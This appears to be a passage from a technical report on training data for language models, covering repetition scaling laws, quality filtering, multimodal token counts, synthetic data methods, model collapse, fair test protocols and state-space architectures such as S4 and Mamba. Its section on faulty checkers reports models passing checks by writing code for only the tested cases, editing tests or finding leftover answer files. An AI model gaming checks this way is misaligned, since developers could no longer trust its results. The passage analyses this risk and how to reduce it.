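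The fit gave E = 1.35, A = 205, α = 0.283, B = 16,597 and β = 0.435. For repetition, ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. For paraphrasing, ln K = 30.50, ρ = −1.52 and σ = −1.30. Take a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion distinct tokens, or 20 per parameter. Its ceiling for repetition is R* = 4.0, and the law gives:

| Training data | Worth in fresh tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 12 billion | 2.71 |
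| Four passes | 37 billion | 2.44 |
| 16 passes | 59 billion | 2.37 |
| Unlimited passes | 60 billion | 2.36 |
| Unlimited fresh text | Unlimited | 2.02 |

Qin and colleagues divide training into three regimes, whose boundaries are in the table. As the loss falls from 2.71 to 2.36, the model is compute-bound, because more passes over the same text still help. Between 2.36 and 2.02 it is data-bound, and only fresh text lowers the loss. At 2.02 it is model-bound and needs more parameters. In their experiments, benchmark scores tracked the loss the same way whether the improvement came from fresh, repeated or paraphrased text.

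At 20 tokens per parameter, the ceilings fall quickly as models grow. The last two rows lie well outside the range of the experiments:

| Parameters | R* for repetition | R* for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 13.6 | 35 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 70 billion | 0.6 | 0.002 |

On the same text, a larger model gains about as much from extra passes as a smaller one. Multiplying out the powers for repetition gives R* ∝ D^−0.42 × N^0.01, so R* falls as the amount of text (D) grows but hardly depends on model size (N). The ceiling is lower further down the table because each larger model comes with more text.

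At 100 trillion distinct tokens and 20 tokens per parameter, the law gives an R* of about 0.1, so unlimited repetition would raise the effective stock from 100 trillion tokens to only 110 trillion. That figure deserves little weight, because 100 trillion tokens is more than 3,000 times the largest dataset in the experiments. The coefficients are also sensitive to a small number of runs. Qin and colleagues removed 15 outliers from 356 runs before fitting, which changed σ for repetition from −0.63 to −0.41. The law's typical error on repetition runs is about 3.5% of the loss, or 0.09 in the example above, which is slightly more than the difference between four passes and unlimited passes.

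The law did pass one test of extrapolation. When Qin and colleagues fitted it only to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, it predicted the loss of models up to 20 times larger with a typical error of 8%. It also fitted repetition runs clearly better than an older law with a constant ceiling. The law's general trend is therefore more credible than its exact numbers. A repeated token is probably worth less in a large dataset than in a small one, and a fixed multiplier of 2 to 5 is probably too high for the largest runs.

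The paraphrases may have failed to help large models because the model that wrote them was too small, at 1.7 billion parameters. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used an 8-billion-parameter model to write 32 paraphrases of every document in a 200-million-token dataset, and trained a 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The trained model performed as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text. About 3.7 billion tokens of paraphrase thus had the same effect as 96 million tokens of new real text, although the comparison model had already trained on the real text as many times as was useful. Joining each document's paraphrases into one long document raised the multiple to 1.64, and inserting model-written explanations between its parts raised it to 1.80.

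### Why the best filter depends on the size of the run

To filter web text, a developer first labels a sample of pages, often by prompting a language model to rate how informative each one is. The developer then trains a small classifier to reproduce those ratings, runs it on billions of pages, and keeps the pages that score above a threshold. Another method scores each page by how well a small language model predicts its text.

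A strict quality filter gives better text but less of it. Suppose a developer has 100 trillion tokens of deduplicated text and a strict filter keeps the best 10 trillion. A small model that trains on 5 trillion tokens can get them all from the filtered set without repeating any. For a large model that trains on 60 trillion, the developer has to either make six passes over the filtered set or loosen the filter to get 60 trillion different tokens.

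The token-effectiveness function gives the break-even point for strict filtering. If R* is 4, six passes over 10 trillion tokens are equivalent to 10 × (1 + 4 × (1 − e^(−5/4))) = 38.5 trillion fresh tokens, so strict filtering is better only if the filtered tokens are at least 1.6 times as useful as the loosely filtered ones. If R* is 1, they have to be three times as useful. Larger training runs need more passes over the filtered data, so their best threshold is looser.

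Large models may also lose less from poor text, because learning it takes up a smaller share of their capacity. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment in which the best dataset was only 10% of the original web text, and adding the rest seemed no better than repeating that 10%. A filter tuned on small, short training runs will tend to be too strict for a large run, because the small runs never use up the good text.

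### How images, sound and video become tokens

A Transformer can process anything that software can turn into a sequence of vectors. For an image, software usually cuts the picture into small squares. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Each square has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, which a learned matrix turns into one vector as wide as a text token's. For sound, software measures the strength of each frequency in short, overlapping windows, and an encoder turns each group of windows into a vector. Video becomes a series of sampled frames, along with tokens for the sound.

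The model can take such vectors as input, but it can't predict them the way it predicts words. To train a model to produce images or sound, developers use a tokenizer that replaces each piece with the closest match from a fixed list of several thousand patterns. The model can then predict which pattern comes next.

This difference affects how much a model can learn from a dataset. If images are only inputs, the loss comes entirely from the accompanying text. A 196-token photograph with a 15-word caption then adds 215 tokens to the count but gives the model only about 19 predictions to learn from.

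### Why a token count overstates what video teaches

Suppose a developer samples one frame a second and turns each into 258 tokens, which is within the range of hundreds that image encoders often use. An hour of video then comes to

3,600 × 258 = 928,800, or about 0.93 million tokens

That is as many tokens as seven or eight novels, and training on them takes as much compute. Other ways of counting the same hour give far smaller numbers:

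| What the count measures | Tokens per hour |
|---|---|
| Frames at 258 tokens each | 929,000 |
| Text equivalent at 30 tokens a second | 108,000 |
| Transcript of continuous speech | 7,500–12,000 |

The transcript estimate is based on an assumed speaking rate of 100 to 160 words a minute. The middle row uses the conversion in Villalobos and colleagues, who treat a second of video as one image and an image as 30 text tokens. The 30 is the geometric mean of two figures about a hundredfold apart: an estimate that an image carries at least as much information as three text tokens, and the hundreds of tokens per image that encoders use. The true number of text tokens per image could easily be ten times higher or lower.

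Most of the 929,000 tokens are redundant. In a recorded lecture, one frame is nearly identical to the next, and much of what a language model could learn is in the speech. The count also depends on the tokenizer. Halving the number of tokens per frame halves the count without removing any footage, so the sum of video and text tokens has little meaning.

### Joint training and transfer to text

A simple way to include other kinds of data in the scaling law for text is to give them their own effectiveness:

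L(text) = E + A/N^α + B/(D + τM)^β

M is the number of image, sound or video tokens, and τ is how much one of them helps a model with text, relative to a fresh text token. If an image of 258 tokens helps as much as 3 to 30 text tokens, τ is between about 0.01 and 0.12. These values rest on guesses about information content. Only training runs can measure τ, which could be zero or negative.

A developer who has run out of fresh text can train on the old text again. By the Compute-Data law, the next repeated token is worth e^(−r/R*) of a fresh one. For the 600-million-parameter model above, that is 0.47 after four passes and 0.02 after 16. After four passes, video with a τ of 0.05 would therefore be a worse use of compute than repeating the text, but after 16 it would be a better one.

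Different kinds of data also compete for a model's parameters. Under the corrected scaling law, using 10% of a model's capacity for images would raise its text loss by about 0.013 at 1 billion parameters, but only 0.003 at 100 billion. Images can therefore harm text performance in a small experiment even when they would help in a larger model.

Direct evidence of transfer is limited. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues of several kinds of data, which found some synergy between text and another kind of data when a model trained on an even mix of the two. That is evidence that τ can be positive, but better prediction doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. To test reasoning, researchers could train one model on text alone and another on the same text plus video, then give both the same written problems. They would also need to train a third model on more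 passes over the text, using as much compute as the second, since otherwise any gain might come from longer training.

### How much image and video data would add

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the images people took over ten years are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens. For video, they start from the 500 hours that users upload to YouTube every minute, or about 0.95 trillion seconds a year. At 30 tokens per second of video, ten years of uploads come to 284 trillion tokens. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic, and if it also has 7% of all video, the total is about 4,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues report 1,350 trillion, which matches a rate of 10 tokens per second instead of the 30 they state.

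If 20% of the video is worth using, as with web text, the higher figure adds 800 trillion effective tokens to the 300 trillion of text. With use growing 2.4× a year, that delays exhaustion by only about a year and a half. Video is much easier to produce than text, however. If the 7 billion camera sensors made in 2020 all ran continuously, they could record about a thousand times the existing stock in a year, though most of that footage would show very little happening.

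## How to make synthetic training data and test whether it helps

A developer who runs short of natural text can use a model to generate synthetic text. The supply has no fixed limit, but the synthetic text can't add facts about the world that were missing from both the model's training data and its prompt. New information has to come from the text the model is rewriting, from a stronger model, or from a program that checks answers. Knowing which source a method relies on helps predict where the method will stop working.

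Synthetic data can also help without adding information, because a model learns only part of what a text contains. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B trained further on 1.3 million tokens of articles. Repeating the articles improved its accuracy on questions about them by up to 3.5%. When the same model rewrote the articles into 840 million tokens and trained on its own rewrites, accuracy improved by 16.6%.

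### Rephrasing existing text

The developer prompts a model, called the generator, to rewrite each document in a new form, such as an encyclopedia article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Software discards the bad rewrites and mixes the rest with the originals. The method became popular in 2024 under the name WRAP. The information in the rewrites comes from the source text, unless the generator adds something from memory, which may be true or false.

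Small models often produce synthetic text that is unfaithful to its source. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had a 1-billion-parameter model turn web documents into tasks such as questions with answers, and only 34.8% of the results were faithful. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for text that was well written, faithful and useful for training, which raised the share to 96.1%. The judge that measured faithfulness was also part of the reward, which could have inflated the result, but an independent count of names carried over from the source also improved.

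Generators tend to cut long documents short. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter Chinese model, describes splitting a document into pieces, rewriting them in order with the earlier text as context, and joining the results. Software then compares the meaning of each rewrite with that of its source.

The format of rewritten text matters more than its new wording. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased, and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The best natural dataset, DCLM, scored 13.77. Rewriting web pages as math problems gave 15.31 and as tables 14.83, but rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia gave only 13.14.

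### Writing new documents from seed topics

One method is to give a language model a topic or a few keywords and have it write a document from scratch, often a textbook chapter. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known in 2023. The topic or keywords supply some of the information, and the rest comes from what the model learned in training, including anything it learned wrong.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) took keywords from web pages and had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbooks about them. Models trained only on these textbooks had a notably higher loss on other text. Models with 1 billion parameters trained on one third textbooks and two thirds web text overtook those trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two thirds textbooks stayed behind.

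Recombining material from different seed documents makes synthetic data more varied. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* describes SynthLLM, a system that extracts concepts from many documents and combines them into new training data. In mathematics, the gains from this data faded near 300 billion tokens.

Much of the benefit of generated textbooks may come from packing more facts into each token. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the data-curation company DatologyAI compared Cosmopedia, a collection of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories, with plain summaries of web pages. The summaries came from a much smaller model and a one-line prompt, but models trained on either dataset scored about 47% on average, compared with 45.5% for those trained on repeated web text.

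### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) produces training data for another (the student). The teacher can supply finished answers or its probabilities for every possible next token. The probabilities carry more information because they show the student which other tokens were plausible. The new information comes from the teacher's parameters, and so indirectly from the teacher's training data.

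Training on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model can make a small model much better than its developer's own data would allow. This helps the lab with the best model less, because it has no stronger teacher to use. Any comparison that leaves out the teacher's own training also undercounts the compute behind the result.

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the teacher is no stronger than the student. They used self-distillation, training models on the output of earlier models with the same design and data, then averaged the predictions of several such models in an ensemble. As they added models, the loss approached 3.32, compared with 3.31 for an ensemble of ordinary models, so self-distillation added nothing beyond the benefit of averaging. Rephrasing lowered the limiting loss by at least 0.12.

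Rephrasing also uses an outside generator, so its gains could come from distillation. If they did, a larger generator should help. Niklaus and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter generator gave a score of 14.76, below the 15.31 from a 1-billion-parameter one. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter generator beat a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter one brought no further gain. Evidently, a generator has to be good enough to rewrite text, but additional knowledge adds little. The case against distillation is weaker for the megadocs that contain model-written explanations, since a stronger model can explain things that the source leaves out.

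### What the pretraining experiments found

The most useful experiments compare rephrasing with repeating the same natural text:

| Experiment | Natural text, repeated | As much unique natural text | With rephrased text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondWeb, 1 billion parameters, 14 benchmarks | 45.5% | 46.2% | 49.2% |
| Yu and Xiong, 2 billion parameters, 9 benchmarks | 54.5% | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| Kimi K2, early version, short factual questions | 23.8% | Not tested | 28.9% |

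In the first row, a model saw 10 billion tokens of good web text either twice, or once alongside a rephrased copy. In the second, the model had a tenth of the natural text that the Chinchilla rule calls for, and Yu and Xiong trained each version until it stopped improving. Kimi K2's developers compared ten passes over Wikipedia text with one pass over ten different rephrasings. They also tried ten passes over a single rephrasing, which scored 27.4%. About 70% of the gain therefore came from the first rephrasing and the rest from the other nine. In the production run, they rephrased each large collection at most twice.

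In the first two rows, rephrased text beat the same amount of new natural text, which is surprising because rephrasing draws its information from the source text. The benchmarks explain at least part of this result, since they consist mostly of questions and rephrased text contains many questions with answers. Yu and Xiong's model scored higher than the one trained on unique text on CommonsenseQA (47.3% to 41.7%) but lower on HellaSwag (53.9% to 56.5%), which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage. They had also measured usefulness against FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks. Niklaus and colleagues saw the same pattern. Rephrasing text as tables raised the score on a reading-comprehension test by 18.7 points over DCLM and lowered the HellaSwag score. Answering questions well is valuable, but post-training might teach the same skill with less compute.

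The megadocs experiment avoids this problem by measuring loss on ordinary web text. With 32 rephrasings per document, the loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41. Kim and colleagues convert losses into amounts of data with the formula L = 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23, which gives

((3.55 − 1.89) ÷ (3.41 − 1.89))^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.5

That is their 1.48-fold gain in data efficiency. Yu and Xiong report that when the model had a tenth of the Chinchilla amount, their method was equivalent to 3.4 to 5.2 times as much unique text as repetition was, measured on benchmarks. Much of the difference probably comes from measuring the gains differently, although the methods differ too.

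Joining the rewrites into megadocs helped partly by delaying overfitting, which is when a model memorizes its training data and gets worse on new text. The best megadoc runs made 32 passes over the real text, compared with 16 for separate rephrasings, and took five times as many training steps. When Kim and colleagues trained on megadocs with the settings that suited separate rephrasings, megadocs still helped, but the gain no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

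Some of the largest reported speedups depend on a weak baseline. DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. That is a 7.7-fold speedup, but it fell to 2.7-fold against Nemotron-Synth, a strong public set of rephrased text. DatologyAI also sells data curation and started from better source text than RedPajama. Kang and colleagues likewise report that training on a mixture with one third rephrased text was 5 to 10 times faster than training on unfiltered web text. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, natural datasets alone scored from 8.83 to 13.77, a wider gap than the 3.4 points by which their best synthetic dataset beat DCLM.

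Researchers disagree about how much of the training data should be synthetic. Kang and colleagues found that about 30% worked best for rephrased text, while Niklaus and colleagues found 60–80% and Kim and colleagues 75–90%. Kim and colleagues had only 200 million tokens of real text, and developers with less real text have more reason to use synthetic text. All three groups got better results from mixtures than from synthetic text alone.

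Studies also disagree about how much synthetic text helps large models. Kang and colleagues' extrapolations suggest that it helps them less, and the scaling law that Qin and colleagues fitted predicts almost no benefit from paraphrasing above 7 billion parameters. But Kim and colleagues saw bigger gains in a 1.5-billion-parameter model than in a 300-million-parameter one, and BeyondWeb's lead was about the same at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters, still learned facts better from rephrased text. Synthetic text therefore probably still helps large models, but we don't know how much.

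### Model collapse

Repeated training on model output can destroy variety. Take a normal distribution with a variance of 1, draw 100 samples, and use their mean and variance to define a new normal distribution. Then draw 100 samples from that, and so on. On average, the variance of n samples around their own mean is (n − 1)/n of the true value, so the expected variance falls by 1% a generation. After 100 generations it is

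0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The typical outcome is worse than the average, at about 0.13, because a few lucky runs pull the average up. Extreme values disappear fastest. About one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the center of the original distribution, but only about one in 1.4 million lies that far out if the center stays the same and the variance falls to 37% of the original.

Larger samples slow the loss, but a rare enough fact can still disappear from a dataset of any size. If one document in n contains a fact, and a model writes n new documents with the same frequencies, the chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37% for large n. When that happens, the next model cannot learn the fact if it is trained only on these documents.

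When each model trains on the previous model's output, the models gradually lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. Shumailov and colleagues described this effect in 2023 and called it model collapse. Kang and colleagues cite later work in which as little as 1% synthetic data harmed a small model trained on simple stories.

The main reply is that developers don't throw away their real data. Suppose each generation keeps the original 100 samples, adds 100 from the latest distribution, and fits the next one to all 200. If v is the current expected variance, the next is approximately

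v′ ≈ 0.4950 + 0.4983v

This settles at about 0.987 however many generations follow, because the original samples limit the error in every fit, though they don't eliminate it. Real data also helped in the megadocs experiment, where adding real text to two rewrites per document lowered the loss from 3.521 to 3.456.

The type of synthetic data matters as well. Kang and colleagues found no degradation from training on rephrased text, but training on their generated textbooks produced some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. A rewrite is tied to a real document, so it can't drift far from the original. Yu and Xiong grouped documents by topic and found that 99.2% stayed in the same group after faithful rephrasing, compared with 42.2% when the generator had no special training.

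Those results cover a single round of generation. Over many rounds, a developer who collects new web pages may no longer know which ones people wrote, so the reply applies best to developers who keep older archives. A generator can also lose variety within one round. Niklaus and colleagues found that 7,619 of 10,000 math problems generated by Qwen 3 began with the same word. SmolLM2 was messier and finished only 68% of its solutions, but it produced better training data.

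### Solutions that a checker accepts

A program that checks answers can add information that neither the source text nor a teacher model contains. The developer gives a model a problem, lets it make many attempts, and has the program test each one by comparing a numerical answer with the correct one, running code or verifying a formal proof. Because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, the attempts that pass can provide training data better than the model's average output.

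If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 10% success rate and 16 attempts, it is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%.

| Success rate per attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% |

The formula applies to one problem at a time. An average success rate of 10% over a set of problems could mean that the model always solves a tenth of them and never solves the rest, in which case extra attempts would not help.

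The simplest way to use the accepted solutions is to train on them as ordinary text. Reinforcement learning instead makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely, then generates new attempts with the improved model, so the data keeps up with the model's current ability. Many methods train the model on the difference between good and bad attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when all 16 attempts fail, which happens 19% of the time if each has a 10% chance of success. It also learns nothing when all 16 succeed, so the developer needs harder problems as the model improves.

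Producing this data takes a lot of compute. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, and at a 10% success rate the model needs ten attempts on average for each accepted solution. Each accepted token then takes about 20N FLOP to produce, compared with 6N to train on. At a 1% success rate, it takes 200N. The checker also returns only pass or fail, which is at most one bit of information for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens.

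Better analysis of a model's attempts can reduce the data needed for training. In *Learning from Contrasts* (2026), one model searches for solutions and a stronger one compares the good and bad paths. This method replaced about 590,000 accepted solutions with 30,000 synthesized ones and cut training from 192 GPU-hours to 10. Producing the examples cost more, but the savings in training covered the difference after two models. The method is partly distillation, because some of the information comes from the stronger model.

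### Building training environments

Training an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, takes more than the question and answer that make up a math problem. It requires an environment consisting of a starting state, instructions, tools and a checker. For a programming task, this might be a copy of a project from before someone fixed a bug, the software it depends on, and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. The builder has to confirm that the task is solvable, that the tests accept correct solutions other than the original one, and that thousands of copies of the environment can run at once and start from the same state.

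Suppose an engineer takes one day, at a cost of $1,000, to build one environment. The developer then runs 80 attempts in it, each 50,000 tokens long, at $2 per million tokens. Those 4 million tokens cost $8, so building the environment costs 125 times as much as using it, and building 10,000 of them would cost $10 million. These prices are assumptions, but they illustrate why developers want models to build environments too. If models could build each one for $10, building and running it would cost about the same. With much longer tasks, computation would make up a larger share of the cost.

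An environment stays useful longer than a batch of examples because each new model can produce fresh data in it until the tasks become too easy. Kimi K2's developers built a system that creates tools, agents and tasks, and trained the model in both simulated and real environments. Simulated environments are easier to produce in large numbers than real ones, but a model can learn habits that work only in the simulation.

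### Faulty checkers and domains without one

Checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. A model can write code that handles only the tested cases, edit the tests, or find the answer in a file that the builder forgot to remove. Suppose a model solves a problem in a fraction p of attempts, and the checker accepts every correct solution and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong is

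(1 − p)f ÷ (p + (1 − p)f)

If a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, 31% of the answers it accepts are wrong when the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, and 83% are wrong when it succeeds in 1%. A checker that works well on easy problems can therefore produce mostly bad data on hard ones. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it rewards whatever passes, and cheating is often easier than solving the problem. Hidden tests, a checker that the model can't modify, and human review of a sample of the highest-scoring attempts reduce the risk. Formal proof checkers are much harder to fool, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

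Many valuable tasks have no reliable checker. No test can settle whether an essay is good, and a business plan's results may take years to arrive. For these tasks, developers use human ratings or have a model grade the work against a list of criteria, so the training signal depends on the criteria and the grader's judgment. Kimi K2's training combines checkable rewards with the model's grades of its own output. A model that grades itself may miss its own errors, and long training against any fixed grader favors work that scores well with that grader, whether or not it is good. Rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where answers can often be checked, is therefore weak evidence of how fast models will improve at these tasks.

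### A test protocol

A fair test gives both sides the same total compute, including the cost of generation:

C = 6NT + 2G(R + W)

N is the size of the trained model, T the number of tokens it trains on, G the size of the generator, R the number of tokens the generator reads and W the number it writes. Qin and colleagues left the compute used for generation out of their figures, and DatologyAI counted only training tokens in its speedups.

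The omission matters most for small models. In the megadocs experiment, the 8-billion-parameter generator used about 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP to write the separate rephrasings, not counting the compute for reading its input. Training the 300-million-parameter model took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The compute used for rephrasing could have improved the baseline instead. Kim and colleagues' results for ensembles suggest that averaging roughly three ordinary models would match the loss from rephrasing. Training all three would take only 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP, even with 32 passes each, although the ensemble would need three times as much compute to run.

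Generating synthetic data takes little compute compared with training a large model. Niklaus and colleagues used 14,700 H100-hours to generate a 486-billion-token dataset. At 40% utilization, training an 8-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 16,400 H100-hours, and a 70-billion-parameter model about 143,000. If several models share the dataset, each model's total should include only part of the generation compute. BeyondWeb's speedup of 7.7 would still be about 6 after counting generation compute, assuming that 40% of the text was synthetic and that an 8-billion-parameter generator read as much as it wrote.

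The baseline model should train on the natural data for as many passes as help, with settings tuned separately for it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) shows how a poorly tuned baseline can create a false gain. Earlier studies had reported that models learn language better after first training on artificial patterns, such as nested brackets or grids that evolve by fixed rules. Stern and colleagues reproduced one such gain, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity (the exponential of the loss). When they changed the network's random starting values, both versions improved, but the baseline improved more and the gap closed. At equal compute, repeating 100 million tokens of natural text gave a lower loss than every kind of artificial data they tried.

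In post-training, it is often better to compare human and synthetic data at equal cost than at equal compute, because people write much of the natural data. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares the two at fixed budgets from $100 to $1,000, with an extra tier of $13,000 for 10,000 human examples. Human examples cost $1.30 each, so $1,000 buys about 770, too few to train on well, while the same money buys far more synthetic ones.

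Evaluations must not overlap with the training data. Software usually checks for overlap by searching for shared runs of words. Niklaus and colleagues found fewer matches in their rephrased text than in its source, with 735 matching documents per billion tokens compared with 841. But rephrasing changes the wording, so a rewritten test question can pass this check. Questions written after the generator's training cutoff are safer. A test should also measure the loss on natural text, to separate general learning from practice at answering questions. Some runs should be repeated with different random seeds, because in Niklaus and colleagues' runs, changing the seed moved scores by 0.16 to 0.49 points, about as much as some of the differences between generators.

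Finally, the test should cover several model sizes, because a gain can vanish with scale. When Stern and colleagues trained on artificial patterns using extra compute on top of the natural-language budget, the patterns helped at 50 and 100 million tokens of natural text but not at 1 billion. The trend across model sizes can also depend on the measure. With a tenth of the Chinchilla amount of data, Yu and Xiong's method yielded 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition at 400 million parameters, 3.7 times at 1.1 billion and 3.4 times at 2 billion. Extending that decline to 70 billion parameters would leave a factor of about 1.3. But over the same three sizes, the method went from closing 79% of the accuracy gap between repeated and unique text to closing 124% of it.

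## How state-space models process a sequence

A better network design, like better data, can get more from the same compute. The main alternative to attention is the state-space model. A Transformer's KV cache grows with the text, while a state-space model keeps a fixed-size summary, called the state, and updates it with each token.

### From an equation to an update rule

Engineers used state-space models long before machine learning did, to describe systems that change over time. The equations are

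h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

Here x is the input, h the state and y the output. In a leaking water tank, for example, x is the inflow and h is the water level. A determines how the state changes by itself. For the tank, A is negative because a fuller tank leaks faster. B determines how strongly the input affects the state, and C determines how the output depends on the state. In a neural network, the state has N numbers, A is an N × N matrix, and training sets the values of A, B and C.

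Text arrives one token at a time, so the model needs a rule that goes from one token to the next. Suppose each token lasts for a time Δ. With no input, the state would change by a factor of exp(ΔA) in that time. Adding the input gives

h_t = exp(ΔA) h_{t−1} + ΔB x_t

Take a state of one number, with A = −0.693 and B, C and Δ all equal to 1. Then exp(ΔA) is 0.5, and for the inputs 4, 0 and 2 the state goes through these values:

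h_1 = 0.5 × 0 + 4 = 4

h_2 = 0.5 × 4 + 0 = 2

h_3 = 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3

Since C is 1, the outputs are also 4, 2 and 3.

The term ΔB is an approximation. If the input stays constant during the step, the exact factor is A⁻¹(exp(ΔA) − 1)B, which is 0.72 here instead of 1. With Δ = 0.1, the exact factor is 0.0966 and the approximation is 0.1, so the error is small when the steps are short. According to *Mamba-3 Part 2* on Tri Dao's blog, the papers on the first Mamba models described the exact formula, but the released code used ΔB. The approximation worked well anyway, partly because training can adjust B to compensate.

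### Parallel training and step-by-step generation

During training the software knows the whole text in advance, so it doesn't have to go through the steps in order. Writing out h_3 in terms of the inputs gives

h_3 = 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 3

The weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 depend only on how far back an input lies, so the same list of weights works at every position. Sliding this list along the text is a convolution, and a standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, computes all the outputs together.

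A convolution works only if A, B, C and Δ are the same for every token. When they vary, the software can use a parallel scan. Each step multiplies the state by some number a and adds some number b, so a pair (a, b) describes it. Two steps in a row are equivalent to a single step:

(a₁, b₁) then (a₂, b₂) = (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂)

The three steps above are (0.5, 4), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 2). The first two combine into (0.25, 2), and adding the third gives (0.125, 3), which turns an empty state into 3. A chip can combine all neighboring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, so it computes the final state of a 1,024-step sequence in 10 rounds and the states in between in about 10 more. Older recurrent networks applied a nonlinear function to the state after every token, which prevented this shortcut.

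To generate text, the model needs only the latest state. After computing h_3, it can discard all three inputs, and computing the next token takes the same work after three tokens as after three million. But the model can't recover a detail that the state has lost, which limits exact recall.

### S4 and long memory

Early state-space models lost information about past inputs too quickly. In the example above, an input's weight halves with every token, so after 100 tokens it is 8 × 10⁻³¹. The training signal needed to learn to use distant inputs shrinks in the same way.

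*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced S4, a model built around a choice of A called the HiPPO matrix. The matrix's entry in row n and column k, both counted from 0, is −√((2n + 1)(2k + 1)) below the diagonal, −(n + 1) on the diagonal and 0 above it. With this matrix, the state holds the coefficients of a curve fitted to the whole history of inputs, so it retains old inputs, though in less detail. In an earlier model, replacing a random A with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy from 60% to 98% at recognizing handwritten digits read one pixel at a time.

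That earlier model was too slow to be practical because computing the convolution weights requires repeated multiplication by A, which takes on the order of N²L operations for L tokens. The usual shortcut is to change coordinates so that A becomes diagonal and each number in the state evolves separately. For the HiPPO matrix, this change involves numbers as large as 2^(4N/3), or about 5 × 10²⁵ when N is 64, and rounding errors ruin the result. S4 splits the matrix into a part that can be diagonalized without these errors and a simple correction. The work then grows roughly with N + L, and S4 ran up to 30 times faster than its predecessor with 400 times less memory.

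S4 was the first model to solve Path-X, a test in which the model reads a picture as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and decides whether a path connects two points. It scored 88%, while every earlier model had done no better than guessing. On ordinary text it still trailed Transformers by 0.8 in perplexity.

### Mamba and input-dependent selection

S4 applies the same A, B, C and Δ to every token. It can give recent tokens more weight than old ones, but it can't select tokens based on their content, such as keeping a name and ignoring an "um". Gu and Dao (2023) demonstrated this problem in *Mamba* with Selective Copying, a task in which a model has to memorize a few marked tokens scattered at random among filler. An S4 layer scored 18.3% on this task.

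Their solution was to compute Δ, B and C from the current token. Most of the benefit comes from Δ. A large Δ wipes the old state and takes in the new input, and a small Δ preserves the state and ignores the input. In the simplest case, with a state of one number, A = −1 and B = 1, the exact rule becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t

where g_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. Suppose the inputs are 5, 9 and 9, and only the 5 matters. If g is 1 for the first token and 0 for the others, the state stays at 5. With g fixed at 0.5 it ends at 7.4, of which the 5 contributes only 0.6. In Selective Copying, this change alone raised the score from 18.3% to 97.0%, and the complete Mamba design reached 99.8%.

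Selection rules out convolution, so Mamba trains with a scan. The states for a whole text take up N times as much memory as the inputs, and moving them to and from HBM would be slow. Mamba's software keeps them in the chip's fast SRAM, writes only the outputs to HBM, and recomputes the states during backpropagation.

In tests of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba was the first model without attention to match a strong, modern Transformer recipe on text. Gu and Dao also report that Mamba matches Pythia models twice its size. Pythia is a set of open Transformers that used an older recipe, so this result is weaker evidence of how Mamba compares with the best Transformers.

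### Mamba-2 and linear attention

Mamba's scan doesn't use a chip's matrix multipliers, which slows training. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, solved this by simplifying A. In Mamba, each number in the state fades at its own rate. In Mamba-2, all the numbers in one head (a group of channels that share a state) fade by the same factor a_t, which still depends on the token. The output is then

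y_t = sum over i ≤ t of (a_t × … × a_{i+1}) (C_t · B_i) x_i

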